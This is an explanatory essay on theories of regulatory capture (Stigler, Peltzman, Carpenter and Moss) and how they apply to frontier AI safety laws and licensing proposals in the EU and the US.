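# Regulatory capture theories applied to frontier AI safety rulemaking

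## What regulatory capture is, and which AI rules it could affect

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Scholars have used the idea since the 1950s to explain how an agency set up to police railways or airlines could end up protecting them. The economist George Stigler gave it its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. The term now comes up often in arguments over safety rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, and for the companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

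People use the term "regulatory capture" in debates about AI rules to make two opposite complaints. Some say the large developers want strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Others say the same developers want weak rules or none, and have the money and technical knowledge to get their way. Both could be true, of different companies or of different clauses in the same law, and both could be false. Accusations of capture are also easy to make. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) questioned the sincerity of some of them, particularly those made by companies that stood to gain.

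### Influence and capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture strictly. Capture occurs when regulation moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, and when the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. The shift can be in the text of a law or in how officials apply it.

Under that definition, an industry has not captured a regulation just because it benefits from it. Officials may have made a mistake, or a rule that serves the public may also suit the firms. A motive for capture is not enough either, because almost every regulated firm has one. Carpenter and Moss accept that this high bar will miss some real cases, but they think it is far more common to make the opposite mistake of seeing capture wherever a company benefits. They also use "industry" as shorthand, since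 a trade union or a campaign group could in principle capture a rule in the same way.

Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 17 policy experts about the AI industry's influence in the United States, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry actors influencing policymakers through a particular mechanism, such as lobbying or selective release of information. This definition excludes ordinary policy failures, such as a bad law that no company wanted, and good laws that companies lobbied for. Wei and colleagues regard some industry influence as inevitable and desirable, because regulators need technical expertise that the industry has.

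The definition from Wei and colleagues can apply to a single decision, such as weakening one clause, whereas Carpenter and Moss look for a pattern. This difference matters for AI because most of the legislatures that have written a frontier AI law have written only one, and recently. A damaging concession in one statute is evidence of harmful influence, and it becomes good evidence of capture if similar concessions recur in later amendments, in enforcement or in the laws of other jurisdictions.

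Wei and colleagues also group the outcomes that could count as capture by whether they affect a rule's content, its enforcement, or institutions. A rule may be too weak, or so burdensome that it keeps newcomers out. Regulators may spare particular companies from enforcement. A legislature may give an agency too little money to do its work, or a poor national law may displace better state laws.

### The forms capture takes

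The older theorists worried mostly about entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. For example, the cigarette maker Philip Morris lobbied hard in the 2000s for regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Wallach, reviewing the Carpenter and Moss volume in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, finds it easy to read this as an attempt to create conditions that upstart competitors could not survive. That reading is plausible, but it infers the company's motive from the fact that it stood to benefit.

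In corrosive capture, industry weakens, delays or prevents rules that would protect the public. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks and thrifts under their supervision. Carpenter and Moss list these rulings among the plausible modern cases. The agencies used preemption, in which a national law or ruling overrides state law on the same subject. Each of the main proposals for a US federal AI law in 2026 also includes preemption. A strong national rule can replace weak or conflicting state rules, so whether preemption is corrosive depends on how much protection remains afterwards.

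Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, think that corrosive capture is probably now considerably more common than the entry-barrier kind, because much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment, and cuts across industries. Firms usually see such rules as a cost and want less of them. This general tendency doesn't show which kind is more likely in AI, where a handful of firms face rules written specifically for them, much as railways and airlines once did.

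Capture also varies in severity, whichever direction it takes. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with the policy and the agency completely replaced. Weak capture reduces the benefit of a regulation but still leaves the public better off than having none. Moss and Carpenter express this using a regulation's benefits B, its costs K, the loss C that capture causes, and the minimum net benefit η that makes a policy worth having. Capture is weak when B − K − C is above η and strong when it is below. For example, if the benefits are worth 100, the costs are 40 and η is zero, a capture loss of 25 leaves a net gain of 35, so the regulation is still worth keeping. A loss of 70 leaves the public 10 worse off than having no regulation.

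The usual example of strong capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct US agency that controlled which airlines could enter which routes. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department official testified that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they oversaw, and urged a fundamental change in the law. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, gave the FDA's regulation of medical devices as an example of weak capture. Strong and weak capture differ in how much they harm the public, not in how servile the officials are. Capture could therefore be weak even if officials tried only to please an industry, as long as the resulting rule was better than none.

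Evidence that lobbyists damaged an AI safety law is a reason to repair it. Arguing for repeal also requires showing that the damaged law is worse than no law. Even that does not justify deregulation when strong capture is corrosive, because the problem is then too little protection. Carpenter and Moss suggest that the answer in such cases may be to replace the whole framework with a stricter one.

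### Three questions to ask of any rule

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, finds that most conceptions of capture share three components. Put as questions about a particular rule, they are:

1. Did industry change the decision?
2. Did industry gain from the change?
3. Did the public lose by it?

A finding of capture requires at least a yes to all three questions. Carpenter and Moss set a stricter standard for researchers, asking for evidence that the industry acted deliberately and with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. They also ask for an explicit, falsifiable account of the public interest.

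Lobbying is visible, but it is hard to establish whether it changed the decision. Coglianese explains that a researcher has to estimate what the regulator would have done without lobbying and compare that with what it did. A match between what companies wanted and what they got is weak evidence of influence, because several processes could produce it. Carpenter's chapter in the 2014 volume, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, lists some of them: officials may be representing constituents who share the industry's view, they may have good reasons to give some features of an industry extra weight, or the public and the industry may want the same thing. He considers the capture literature's standards of evidence rather low.

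An early radio case shows that a convincing account of capture can be wrong. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers attributed the refusal to established stations that wanted to shut out competition. Moss and his co-author Jonathan Decker went back to the record and found that nearly everyone opposed the wider band. Engineers feared interference, and manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete. The broadcasters were split, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion. Moss and Carpenter conclude that there is essentially no evidence of capture in this episode.

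Even good evidence that an industry influenced a rule can leave open whether the influence was capture. The political scientist Susan Webb Yackee studied rulemaking at the US Department of Transportation between 2002 and 2005 and inferred capture from the industry's heavy involvement and consistent success. Wallach objects that her data would look the same if business had simply had better arguments. Counting how often legislators adopted an AI company's suggestions has the same problem. The count measures agreement, and perhaps influence, but it cannot establish capture on its own, because companies that know their own systems will sometimes be right about which clauses would not work.

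Whether an industry has gained from lobbying depends on the baseline. Coglianese imagines an industry that persuades a regulator to cut the cost of a new standard from tens of billions of dollars to mere billions. The industry is better off than under the original proposal but billions worse off than with no standard. An AI developer that softens a bill and then endorses it is in the same position, and observers who choose different baselines will describe the endorsement as a victory or a sacrifice. The useful comparison is usually with the rule that would have passed without the lobbying, which is again hard to estimate.

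A second mistake is to treat the fact that a rule benefits some firms as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. A safety law for frontier AI will help firms that sell audits and developers that already do what the law requires, even if no company ever spoke to a legislator.

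Public loss is the most disputed of the three, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss mention two possible measures, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, and decline to choose between them. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a third, the purpose that Congress wrote into a statute, as upheld by the courts. These measures can conflict. The Minerals Management Service, the US agency responsible for offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, looked like a textbook case of capture because it put energy production first and its staff had improper relationships with oil companies. Yet the political scientist Christopher Carrigan found a broad public consensus behind the priority on production, so by the majoritarian measure that priority served the public interest.

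In AI the disagreement is deeper because it depends on forecasts. Someone who thinks a near-future model could help a person kill thousands of people will see a weakened testing requirement as a grave public loss. Someone who thinks that unlikely, and who expects large benefits from faster development, may see the same change as an improvement. Wei and colleagues note that the goals of regulating general-purpose AI are contested and sometimes conflict, and they don't take a position on which outcomes count as capture. The two popular suspicions also involve different public losses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If large developers have shut out rivals, the public faces higher prices and less choice, whereas if they have weakened a safety rule, it faces a greater risk of accidents and misuse.

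Wallach thinks an accusation of capture presents a charge of bad faith as neutral social science, which relieves the accuser of having to show that the policy is bad. He adds that Carpenter and Moss come close to admitting that no case meets their definition without controversy. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, they say that proof of the extent of capture "remains elusive". The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner wondered in the same volume whether scholars should retire the term.

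The criticism is strong against loose uses of the word "capture" but much weaker against a procedure that assesses public loss separately and openly. For the AI laws, a workable starting point is the legislators' stated purpose, usually preventing catastrophes, with harm to competition and innovation also counted. Readers who reject that standard can then see exactly where they disagree with a finding based on it.

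### Who makes the rules for frontier AI

Three terms recur in nearly all of these rules. A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A threat model describes how an AI model could lead to serious harm, including who acts, what steps they take, and how the AI model helps. For example, a person with some laboratory training might try to make a known pathogen, using an AI model's guidance to get past the stages where amateurs usually fail. A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as break into a simulated company network without human help.

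The threat model identifies a potentially dangerous ability, the evaluation measures whether the AI model has it, and the framework commits the developer to safeguards if it does. Developers write most of these documents and run most of these tests themselves, so they supply much of the information their regulators depend on.

The European Union has the broadest binding law. Article 53 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, those with many possible uses, to document them and give information to the businesses that build on them. For models that pose systemic risk under the Act, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the system against theft and attack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how a company can comply with both articles. The European Commission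 and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assessed the Code as adequate, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance with the Act another way. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

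In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes both laws. Illinois's SB 315 also requires disclosure and adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* (IAPP, 2026) identifies the audits as the law's main distinguishing feature. All three laws apply only to developers above certain thresholds.

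Government institutes in Britain and the United States test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science and technology ministry, evaluates leading models with the companies' agreement, often before release, but cannot forbid a release. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. A commerce secretary created CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably abolish it. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

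Executive Order 14409, issued the same month, added voluntary testing of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the National Security Agency helps set a classified standard, and its director decides which models meet it. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to those models before the first outside partners receive them.

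In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. The draft would require developers to publish a framework covering catastrophic risk, the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and decisions about internal and public use, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Trahan's office. Developers would report critical incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury was imminent, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Auditors licensed by CAISI would check the developers' work. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's preemption clause could displace AI laws in California, New York and Illinois.

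Obernolte and Trahan then put forward a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which sets duties by the size of the developer and includes frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under one national standard. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced and was referred to two House committees on 23 July. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that negotiators on a Senate draft want to go further, with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. They also want to override state AI laws.

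The House draft also shows how hard it is to establish influence. In the week it appeared, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company proposed to copy the three state laws into federal law, then preempt the states, and to strengthen CAISI. The blueprint clearly overlaps with the draft, but the state laws were available to both OpenAI and the House drafters, and DLA Piper traces the draft's provisions on CAISI to a longstanding bipartisan measure. The blueprint was published too late to have been the model for the draft. OpenAI could still have made the same requests privately beforehand, but only records of those conversations or successive versions of the draft would show whether they made a difference.

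### Why the maker of the rule matters

Most frontier AI safety rulemaking happens in legislatures or by agreement with companies, whereas the classic literature on capture dealt mainly with agencies. Its standard example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of American railways. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view as it aged, and to satisfy the public demand for supervision in the meantime. Carpenter and Moss remark that the letter proves only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted this. Still, it describes the process that the early theorists had in mind, in which officials are slowly won over after the law has passed.

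Stigler was a partial exception, since his best-known examples, weight limits for trucks and licences for occupations, came largely from state legislatures. The Carpenter and Moss definition covers statutes as well as agency decisions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, also includes both in its account of capture, and adds that an industry is more prone to capture when it innovates quickly, when its resources are concentrated, and when its regulator knows relatively little.

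The three questions apply differently to legislatures than to agencies. Carpenter's standard of statutory purpose suits an agency because a researcher can compare its decisions with the law it administers, but a legislature writing its first AI law has no earlier statute for comparison. Because voters can remove legislators, Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation by elected bodies is less likely to meet their definition of capture than deregulation an agency starts on its own. However, a concession in a statute is hard to undo. They write that once the text favours the industry, even a public-spirited agency will struggle to administer it in the public's favour.

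Legislatures leave a better written record, at least some of the time. Bills often pass through public versions, so a researcher can date a change and look for the letter or meeting that came before it. Agreements with testing institutes seldom leave such a record. They also depend on the companies' consent, so a developer that dislikes the terms can withhold its model, a form of leverage that the railroads did not have over the Interstate Commerce Commission. Influence on the American cyber standard is the hardest to trace, because its threshold is classified and the order gives no public definition of a covered model. Nobody outside the process can check whether developers' advice changed the threshold.

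## Stigler's economic theory of regulation

Stigler explained regulation as a bargain between industries and the politicians who make the law. Most economists at the time thought of it as a government's remedy for market failures such as monopoly. Stigler doubted this, partly because he and Claire Friedland had studied electricity companies and found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers. According to the introduction to *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, an essay collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, this left him asking why regulation that fails in its purpose exists and why it lasts. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he answered that industries want regulation and can offer politicians something in return.

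### What an industry can get from the state

Unlike a private company, the state can force people to hand over money or stop doing business. Stigler lists four ways an industry can profit from this power.

An industry can ask the state for a subsidy. American airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments up to 1968, even if they carried no mail. It can ask the state to keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and the number of licensed interstate truckers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 16,836 in 1955, despite thousands of new applications every year. It can ask for action against substitutes, as butter producers might against margarine, or for help with complements, as when airlines supported federal spending on airports. It can also ask the state to fix prices. Where many firms sell the same thing, each is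 tempted to undercut the rest, so an agreed price tends to hold only if someone with legal power enforces it.

Control of entry is usually worth more to an industry than cash, and Stigler used the American oil import quotas of his day to explain why. The quotas raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, so the public was paying about two dollars for every dollar the industry gained. But any new refiner could claim a share of a cash subsidy. If 50 refiners split $2.5 billion, each gets $50 million, but if the payments attract another 50 firms, each share falls to $25 million. Stigler concluded that an industry prefers cash only when new supply is slow to appear.

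Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, found a gap in this argument. The government could have paid cash only to the oil companies in business on a set date, which would have given newcomers nothing. The theory doesn't explain why a rational political system would instead choose an unnecessarily expensive way to enrich the industry. Stigler had also quickly dismissed national defence as a motive, arguing that a tariff would have served defence more cheaply because the treasury would have kept the proceeds. Posner, writing soon after the Arab oil embargo, questioned that dismissal and thought the quotas might have come from a mixture of public purpose and industry pressure.

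Even an industry that wins favourable regulation gets less than a private cartel would choose for itself. Stigler gives three reasons. First, small firms have more weight in politics than in the market, so the smallest refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. Second, official procedure is slow, and one study found that natural gas sold across state lines, where a federal commission reviewed the price, cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state. Third, outsiders also have influence, so small towns, for example, obtained television channels that did not maximise the broadcasters' revenue.

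### Votes, resources and the size of the stake

An industry that wants regulation has to get it from a political party, which needs votes and resources such as campaign contributions, fund-raising by executives or jobs for party workers. Stigler guessed that legislators also receive payment through their private businesses, which would explain why so many of them are lawyers, since every company can hire a law firm. Competition between parties limits what the governing party can demand, because the industry can help to elect the other one. Sam Peltzman, first a student and then a colleague of Stigler's, thinks the most important element of the theory is its use of ordinary economic tools to analyse politics. In *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989), he describes its politicians as self-interested maximisers "like the rest of us".

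Voters have difficulty blocking the bargain between industries and politicians because elections are rare and settle many issues at once. Stigler imagines a representative who denies ten large industries their favours, and each industry then works to elect someone more obliging. Voters gain a little from each refusal, but most don't know about it, and they won't choose a candidate over oil quotas or shipyards. A representative who would prefer to protect the public may therefore be unable to do so and stay in office.

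Stigler's theory builds partly on an argument that the economist Mancur Olson made in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), according to Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it together. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who gave nothing, so each member is better off letting others contribute. This free-rider problem is worst in large groups, where one person's contribution makes no visible difference.

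Suppose a rule transfers $1 billion a year from the public to four firms through higher prices. Each firm gains $250 million, while each of 330 million people loses about $3. If the campaign for the rule costs $20 million a year, any one of the firms would profit from paying for all of it. For most citizens, an hour of their time reading the bill is worth more than the $3 at stake, and a $3 donation would barely change the result. If 1% of the population gave $3 each, they would raise about $10 million, half the firms' budget, and somebody would first have to find and persuade 3.3 million donors.

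Some people would still pay to fight the rule. A business customer that bears 5% of the cost loses $50 million a year and has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. So does a competitor that the rule would shut out. An organisation that already exists for another purpose may also oppose the rule. Olson and the economist Thomas Moore suggested that lobbying groups get around free riding by selling their members useful services, though Stigler noted that nobody had tested the idea. The four firms have the same advantage when they oppose a safety rule that would cost them $1 billion, so the theory can also explain corrosive capture, although Stigler wrote mostly about entry.

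However, small groups do not always have the advantage. Posner points out that ten firms giving $1,000 each raise the same amount as 10,000 firms giving $1 each. Large groups also have more votes, and some, such as farmers and barbers, have obtained plenty of protection. There must be a best size, at which another member would add more trouble than strength, but the theory does not specify it.

### The evidence from trucks and licences

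Stigler tested the theory on two kinds of state law. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railways. He reasoned that farmers who owned trucks would want generous limits. Railways would want strict limits, especially where their average haul was short, because trucks competed best over short distances. The public would accept heavier trucks where the roads could bear them. He then estimated how the limits varied with these three factors together. The table converts his coefficients into pounds. The t value compares an estimate with its margin of error, and a value of about 2 or more is the usual sign that a result is not due to chance.

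| Difference between states | Change in limit, four-wheel trucks (48 states) | Change in limit, six-wheel trucks (46 states) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers | +3,360 lb (t = 3.99) | +4,370 lb (t = 2.01) |
| 100 more miles in the average rail haul | +2,870 lb (t = 2.77) | +7,880 lb (t = 2.97) |
| 10 percentage points more high-quality road | +2,640 lb (t about 3) | +2,530 lb (t = 1.15) |
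| Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.502 | 0.243 |

All three factors work in the direction Stigler expected. He wrote that all three were statistically significant, but road quality was not significant for six-wheel trucks, and for those trucks the three factors together explain only about a quarter of the variation. Texas and Louisiana provided more direct evidence. They limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

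The other test concerned occupational licensing. For each of 11 occupations, including barbers and embalmers, Stigler recorded the year in which each state first regulated entry. He expected earlier licensing where the occupation had more members relative to the workforce, and so more votes, and where more of its members lived in large cities and could organise more easily. The results were weak. Of the 22 coefficients for individual occupations, nine were significant, all with the expected sign, but the other 13 often had the wrong sign. When he pooled the occupations, urbanisation was significant (t = 4.00) and size was not (t = 0.59). On the pooled estimate, an occupation with 10 percentage points more of its members in large cities was licensed a little over a year earlier.

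That pattern fits Olson's argument better than a simple count of votes, since ease of organisation mattered but size did not. But when Stigler compared licensed and unlicensed occupations using 1960 data, neither size nor urbanisation made a difference. Members of the licensed occupations did earn more, averaging $8,741 against $5,768, and less often worked for businesses that might oppose a licence. He claimed only "a modicum of additional support" from this comparison.

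Both sets of results could also reflect concern for the public. Carrigan and Coglianese, drawing on Carpenter, suggest that states with long rail hauls may have been thinly populated. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety would have allowed them too. Licensing can protect customers who cannot judge a practitioner's skill, and it would do the most good in cities with many practitioners and customers. Stigler's regressions can't separate these explanations from his own. Posner knew of only three studies that tested the economic theory in particular, rather than the general idea that interest groups matter, and thought only the truck study clearly supported it.

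### Why the industry does not get everything

Stigler's account resembles an auction in which one group wins the right to tax everyone else. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, formalised it and reached a different result. In his model, a politician wants the largest possible majority, and a group's support depends on how much it gains or loses. Favouring a bigger group brings in more potential supporters but leaves less for each, so each is less likely to offer support. Taxing the losers more heavily raises more money to distribute but provokes more of them into opposition.

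For an industry whose price the government controls, Peltzman writes political support as M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers object, so M_p is negative. It rises with profit, because producers are grateful, so M_π is positive. Profit itself depends on the price. It climbs as the price goes up, reaches a peak at the monopoly price and then falls as customers give up buying. The politician chooses the price at which a further small increase would gain as much support from producers as it lost from consumers:

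M_p + M_π · π′(p) = 0, which gives π′(p) = −M_p / M_π

Here π′(p) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price. Since M_p is negative and M_π is positive, the right-hand side is positive, so profit is still rising at the chosen price. At the monopoly price π′(p) would be zero, so the politician sets a price below it.

Suppose a politician sets the price of a product that costs $20 to make and sells 100 − p units at price p. Profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), which peaks at $1,600 when the price is $60, the monopoly price. Suppose also that the politician gains one unit of support for each dollar of profit and loses 40 for each dollar on the price. Cutting the price from $60 to $59 reduces profit by only $1, so the politician loses 1 unit of support from the industry and regains 40 from consumers. Each further cut reduces profit by more, and the politician's best price is $40, where profit is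 $1,200. If consumers were so inattentive that each dollar on the price lost only 4 units, the best price would be $58. Voters' ignorance, which is central to Stigler's account, therefore determines how close the price is to the monopoly price, which it reaches only if consumers do not react at all.

Peltzman's model predicts that an industry will give ground to consumers or to smaller firms, so a compromise in the final rule does not refute the economic theory. It doesn't confirm the theory either, because an official honestly balancing interests would also compromise. The model is easier to test on changes over time. It predicts that a regulator will shield producers from part of a fall in demand and pass some of the gains from a boom to consumers, so regulation should favour producers more in a depression.

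### Objections and replies

Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal rulemaking at the White House from 2009 to 2012, calls the claim false in his essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. One of his examples is the 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars, which officials projected would cost more than $600 million a year and which car companies strenuously opposed. Sunstein thinks regulators adopted it because they believed it would do more good than harm. A former official's view of his colleagues' motives is not strong evidence, but the companies' opposition is hard to reconcile with Stigler's claim. Carrigan and Coglianese defend a weaker version of the theory, replying that "as a rule" overstates what Stigler believed. He also wrote that large industries do not always get what they want, and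 his own tests treated influence as a matter of degree.

Within a few years, deregulation posed a problem for the theory. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States removed controls on prices and entry in airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications, and it is not obvious why industries that had acquired such valuable protection would lose it. Peltzman, in the same collection, describes how the theory was nearly right about trucking. In 1970 and 1971 he served on a government committee that favoured more competition in freight. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against reform, while the shippers who stood to gain did little. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that most members had truckers and a union branch in their districts, and the reform failed. But in 1975 Ford, then president, asked his economic advisers for a deregulation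 bill, and within five years Congress had enacted everything on the committee's 1971 agenda.

Peltzman's explanation is that the old system had become too expensive. Railways were going bankrupt, Congress was covering billions of dollars of losses, and high inflation made falling freight prices politically valuable. This fits a broad version of the theory, in which politicians weigh costs as well as favours. But he doesn't claim anyone could have predicted the date, and he concedes that economists still lack a good theory of how regulation begins and ends.

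New rules on pollution, workplace safety and consumer products arrived in the same period, and they were harder for Stigler's theory to explain because industries "invariably resisted" them, as Peltzman writes in a 2022 retrospective quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. Peltzman responds by distinguishing the creation of a regulatory body from its operation. Industry often loses the fight over whether to regulate, but once the agency exists, the companies it oversees have the most reason to deal with it year after year, and they usually have a large say in what it does. Some rules that industry did not want also ended up favouring its biggest members. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective more easily than small ones can, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

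The large firms did not necessarily want those rules, even if they gained from them. Stigler wrote in 1975 that researchers should deduce a law's true purpose from its actual effects, but Carpenter argues in the anniversary collection that this inference is unsound. The established drug companies that stood to gain most from the American medicines laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both of them hard. Carpenter also showed mathematically that a neutral regulator can favour older firms. It has more data on them, so it is less uncertain about their new products and sensibly approves them more readily, which looks from outside like a favour to the industry.

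A regulator can also serve the public badly without industry influence. The economist Andrei Shleifer, in the same volume, blames the European Union's slow supply of Covid-19 vaccines on a purchasing agency whose narrow task was to get a low price. The agency got low prices, but its contracts did not guarantee delivery. Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler hardly distinguished legislators from the officials who work under them, although the two groups have different incentives.

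Posner mainly objected that the theory was too "spongy" to test. Its supporters could attribute protection to ease of organising when an industry had few firms, and to the number of votes when it had thousands. Researchers had also picked industries that looked captured and had seldom studied those that asked for protection and failed, or never asked. Supporters of the theory had largely ignored the consumer laws of the time, on subjects such as lending, packaging and car safety, which did not obviously come from any interest group. Posner was still somewhat optimistic that the theory would improve, because economics had already explained other kinds of behaviour outside markets. He also criticised the older view, that regulation serves the public interest, for never explaining how the public's wishes turn into law.

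### What the theory implies for a few large firms

An industry with a few large firms should be good at politics, because each firm has enough at stake to pay for lobbying and the others would notice if it stopped contributing. Stigler conjectured that more concentrated industries can invest more in getting the laws they want.

It is less clear that such an industry will want protection from competition. A few firms can often keep prices up on their own, so they need the state's help less than barbers or farmers do. Posner had the impression that highly concentrated industries were less likely to obtain favourable regulation. In Peltzman's model, a politician also gains little extra support by moving prices to his preferred level when a few firms already charge a price between the competitive and monopoly levels. So the theory implies that large firms will seek barriers to entry mainly when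 newcomers could otherwise enter cheaply and the firms have no private means of stopping them.

The firms may also disagree about which rules they want. Posner, following Stigler, expected a firm to join the campaign when the form of regulation affected it differently from its rivals, because a firm that stays out has no say in the choice. Competing proposals are therefore likely to come from within the industry. Opposition is likely to come from others with a large stake, such as major customers or firms that the rule would exclude, and the final rule is likely to include concessions to them. If Peltzman's later account is right, the firms will often resist a new law and then work to shape how it operates.

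In a 1975 passage that Carpenter quotes in his essay, Stigler accepted that a policy would contradict his theory if a group with larger benefits and lower costs of political action lost to a group with smaller benefits and higher costs. Where the regulated group is a few large firms, such a policy would be an expensive rule that all of them opposed and no other well-organised group pushed for, but that still passed and stayed in force. The safety and environmental laws of the 1970s come close, but they are not a clean test because, as the legal scholar Richard Epstein points out in the same collection, environmental, disability and civil rights groups had also organised by then and often beat industry.

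## Whether frontier AI safety rules keep competitors out

By Stigler's reasoning, an industry should want control over who may enter it more than any other favour from the state. A frontier AI rule would grant that control most directly by requiring companies to get government permission to train or release a model. Leading developers proposed something close to this in 2023, and much of the suspicion about their motives dates from then.

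### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI development above a certain level of capability. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits, and said he did not want the rules to slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, proposed a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Governments would oversee the writing of safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences. The paper named regulatory capture as one of the scheme's risks.

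A licence is a barrier to newcomers because they have to satisfy the regulator before earning anything. Even an honest agency might have favoured established developers because it would have had more data on them, which is the reason Carpenter gave in the case of drug companies. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, also worried that none of their models could qualify if a licence required safeguards that users could not remove. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was the largest American company releasing open-weight models at the time, so it had a good deal to lose.

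Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing requirement in their legislative framework for AI in September 2023, but Congress did not enact it, and none of the American frontier AI laws passed since then requires a licence. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had earlier supported licensing, told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. It is hard to infer much about OpenAI's motives from this reversal. A company trying to keep rivals out would have been slow to give up its best tool for doing so, but OpenAI may also have realised that a licensing agency could refuse it a licence.

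Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 revived a weaker form of licensing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, it includes government authority to block risky models. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the framework's testing regime to that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. The effect on competitors would depend largely on what happens when the government does nothing. If developers need approval, delay stops them, which hurts a newcomer with little cash more than an established firm. If the government has to act to block a model, delay lets the developer go ahead.

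### Which companies the laws cover

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large frontier developers have to write and publish a safety framework, but other frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a report when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act also puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

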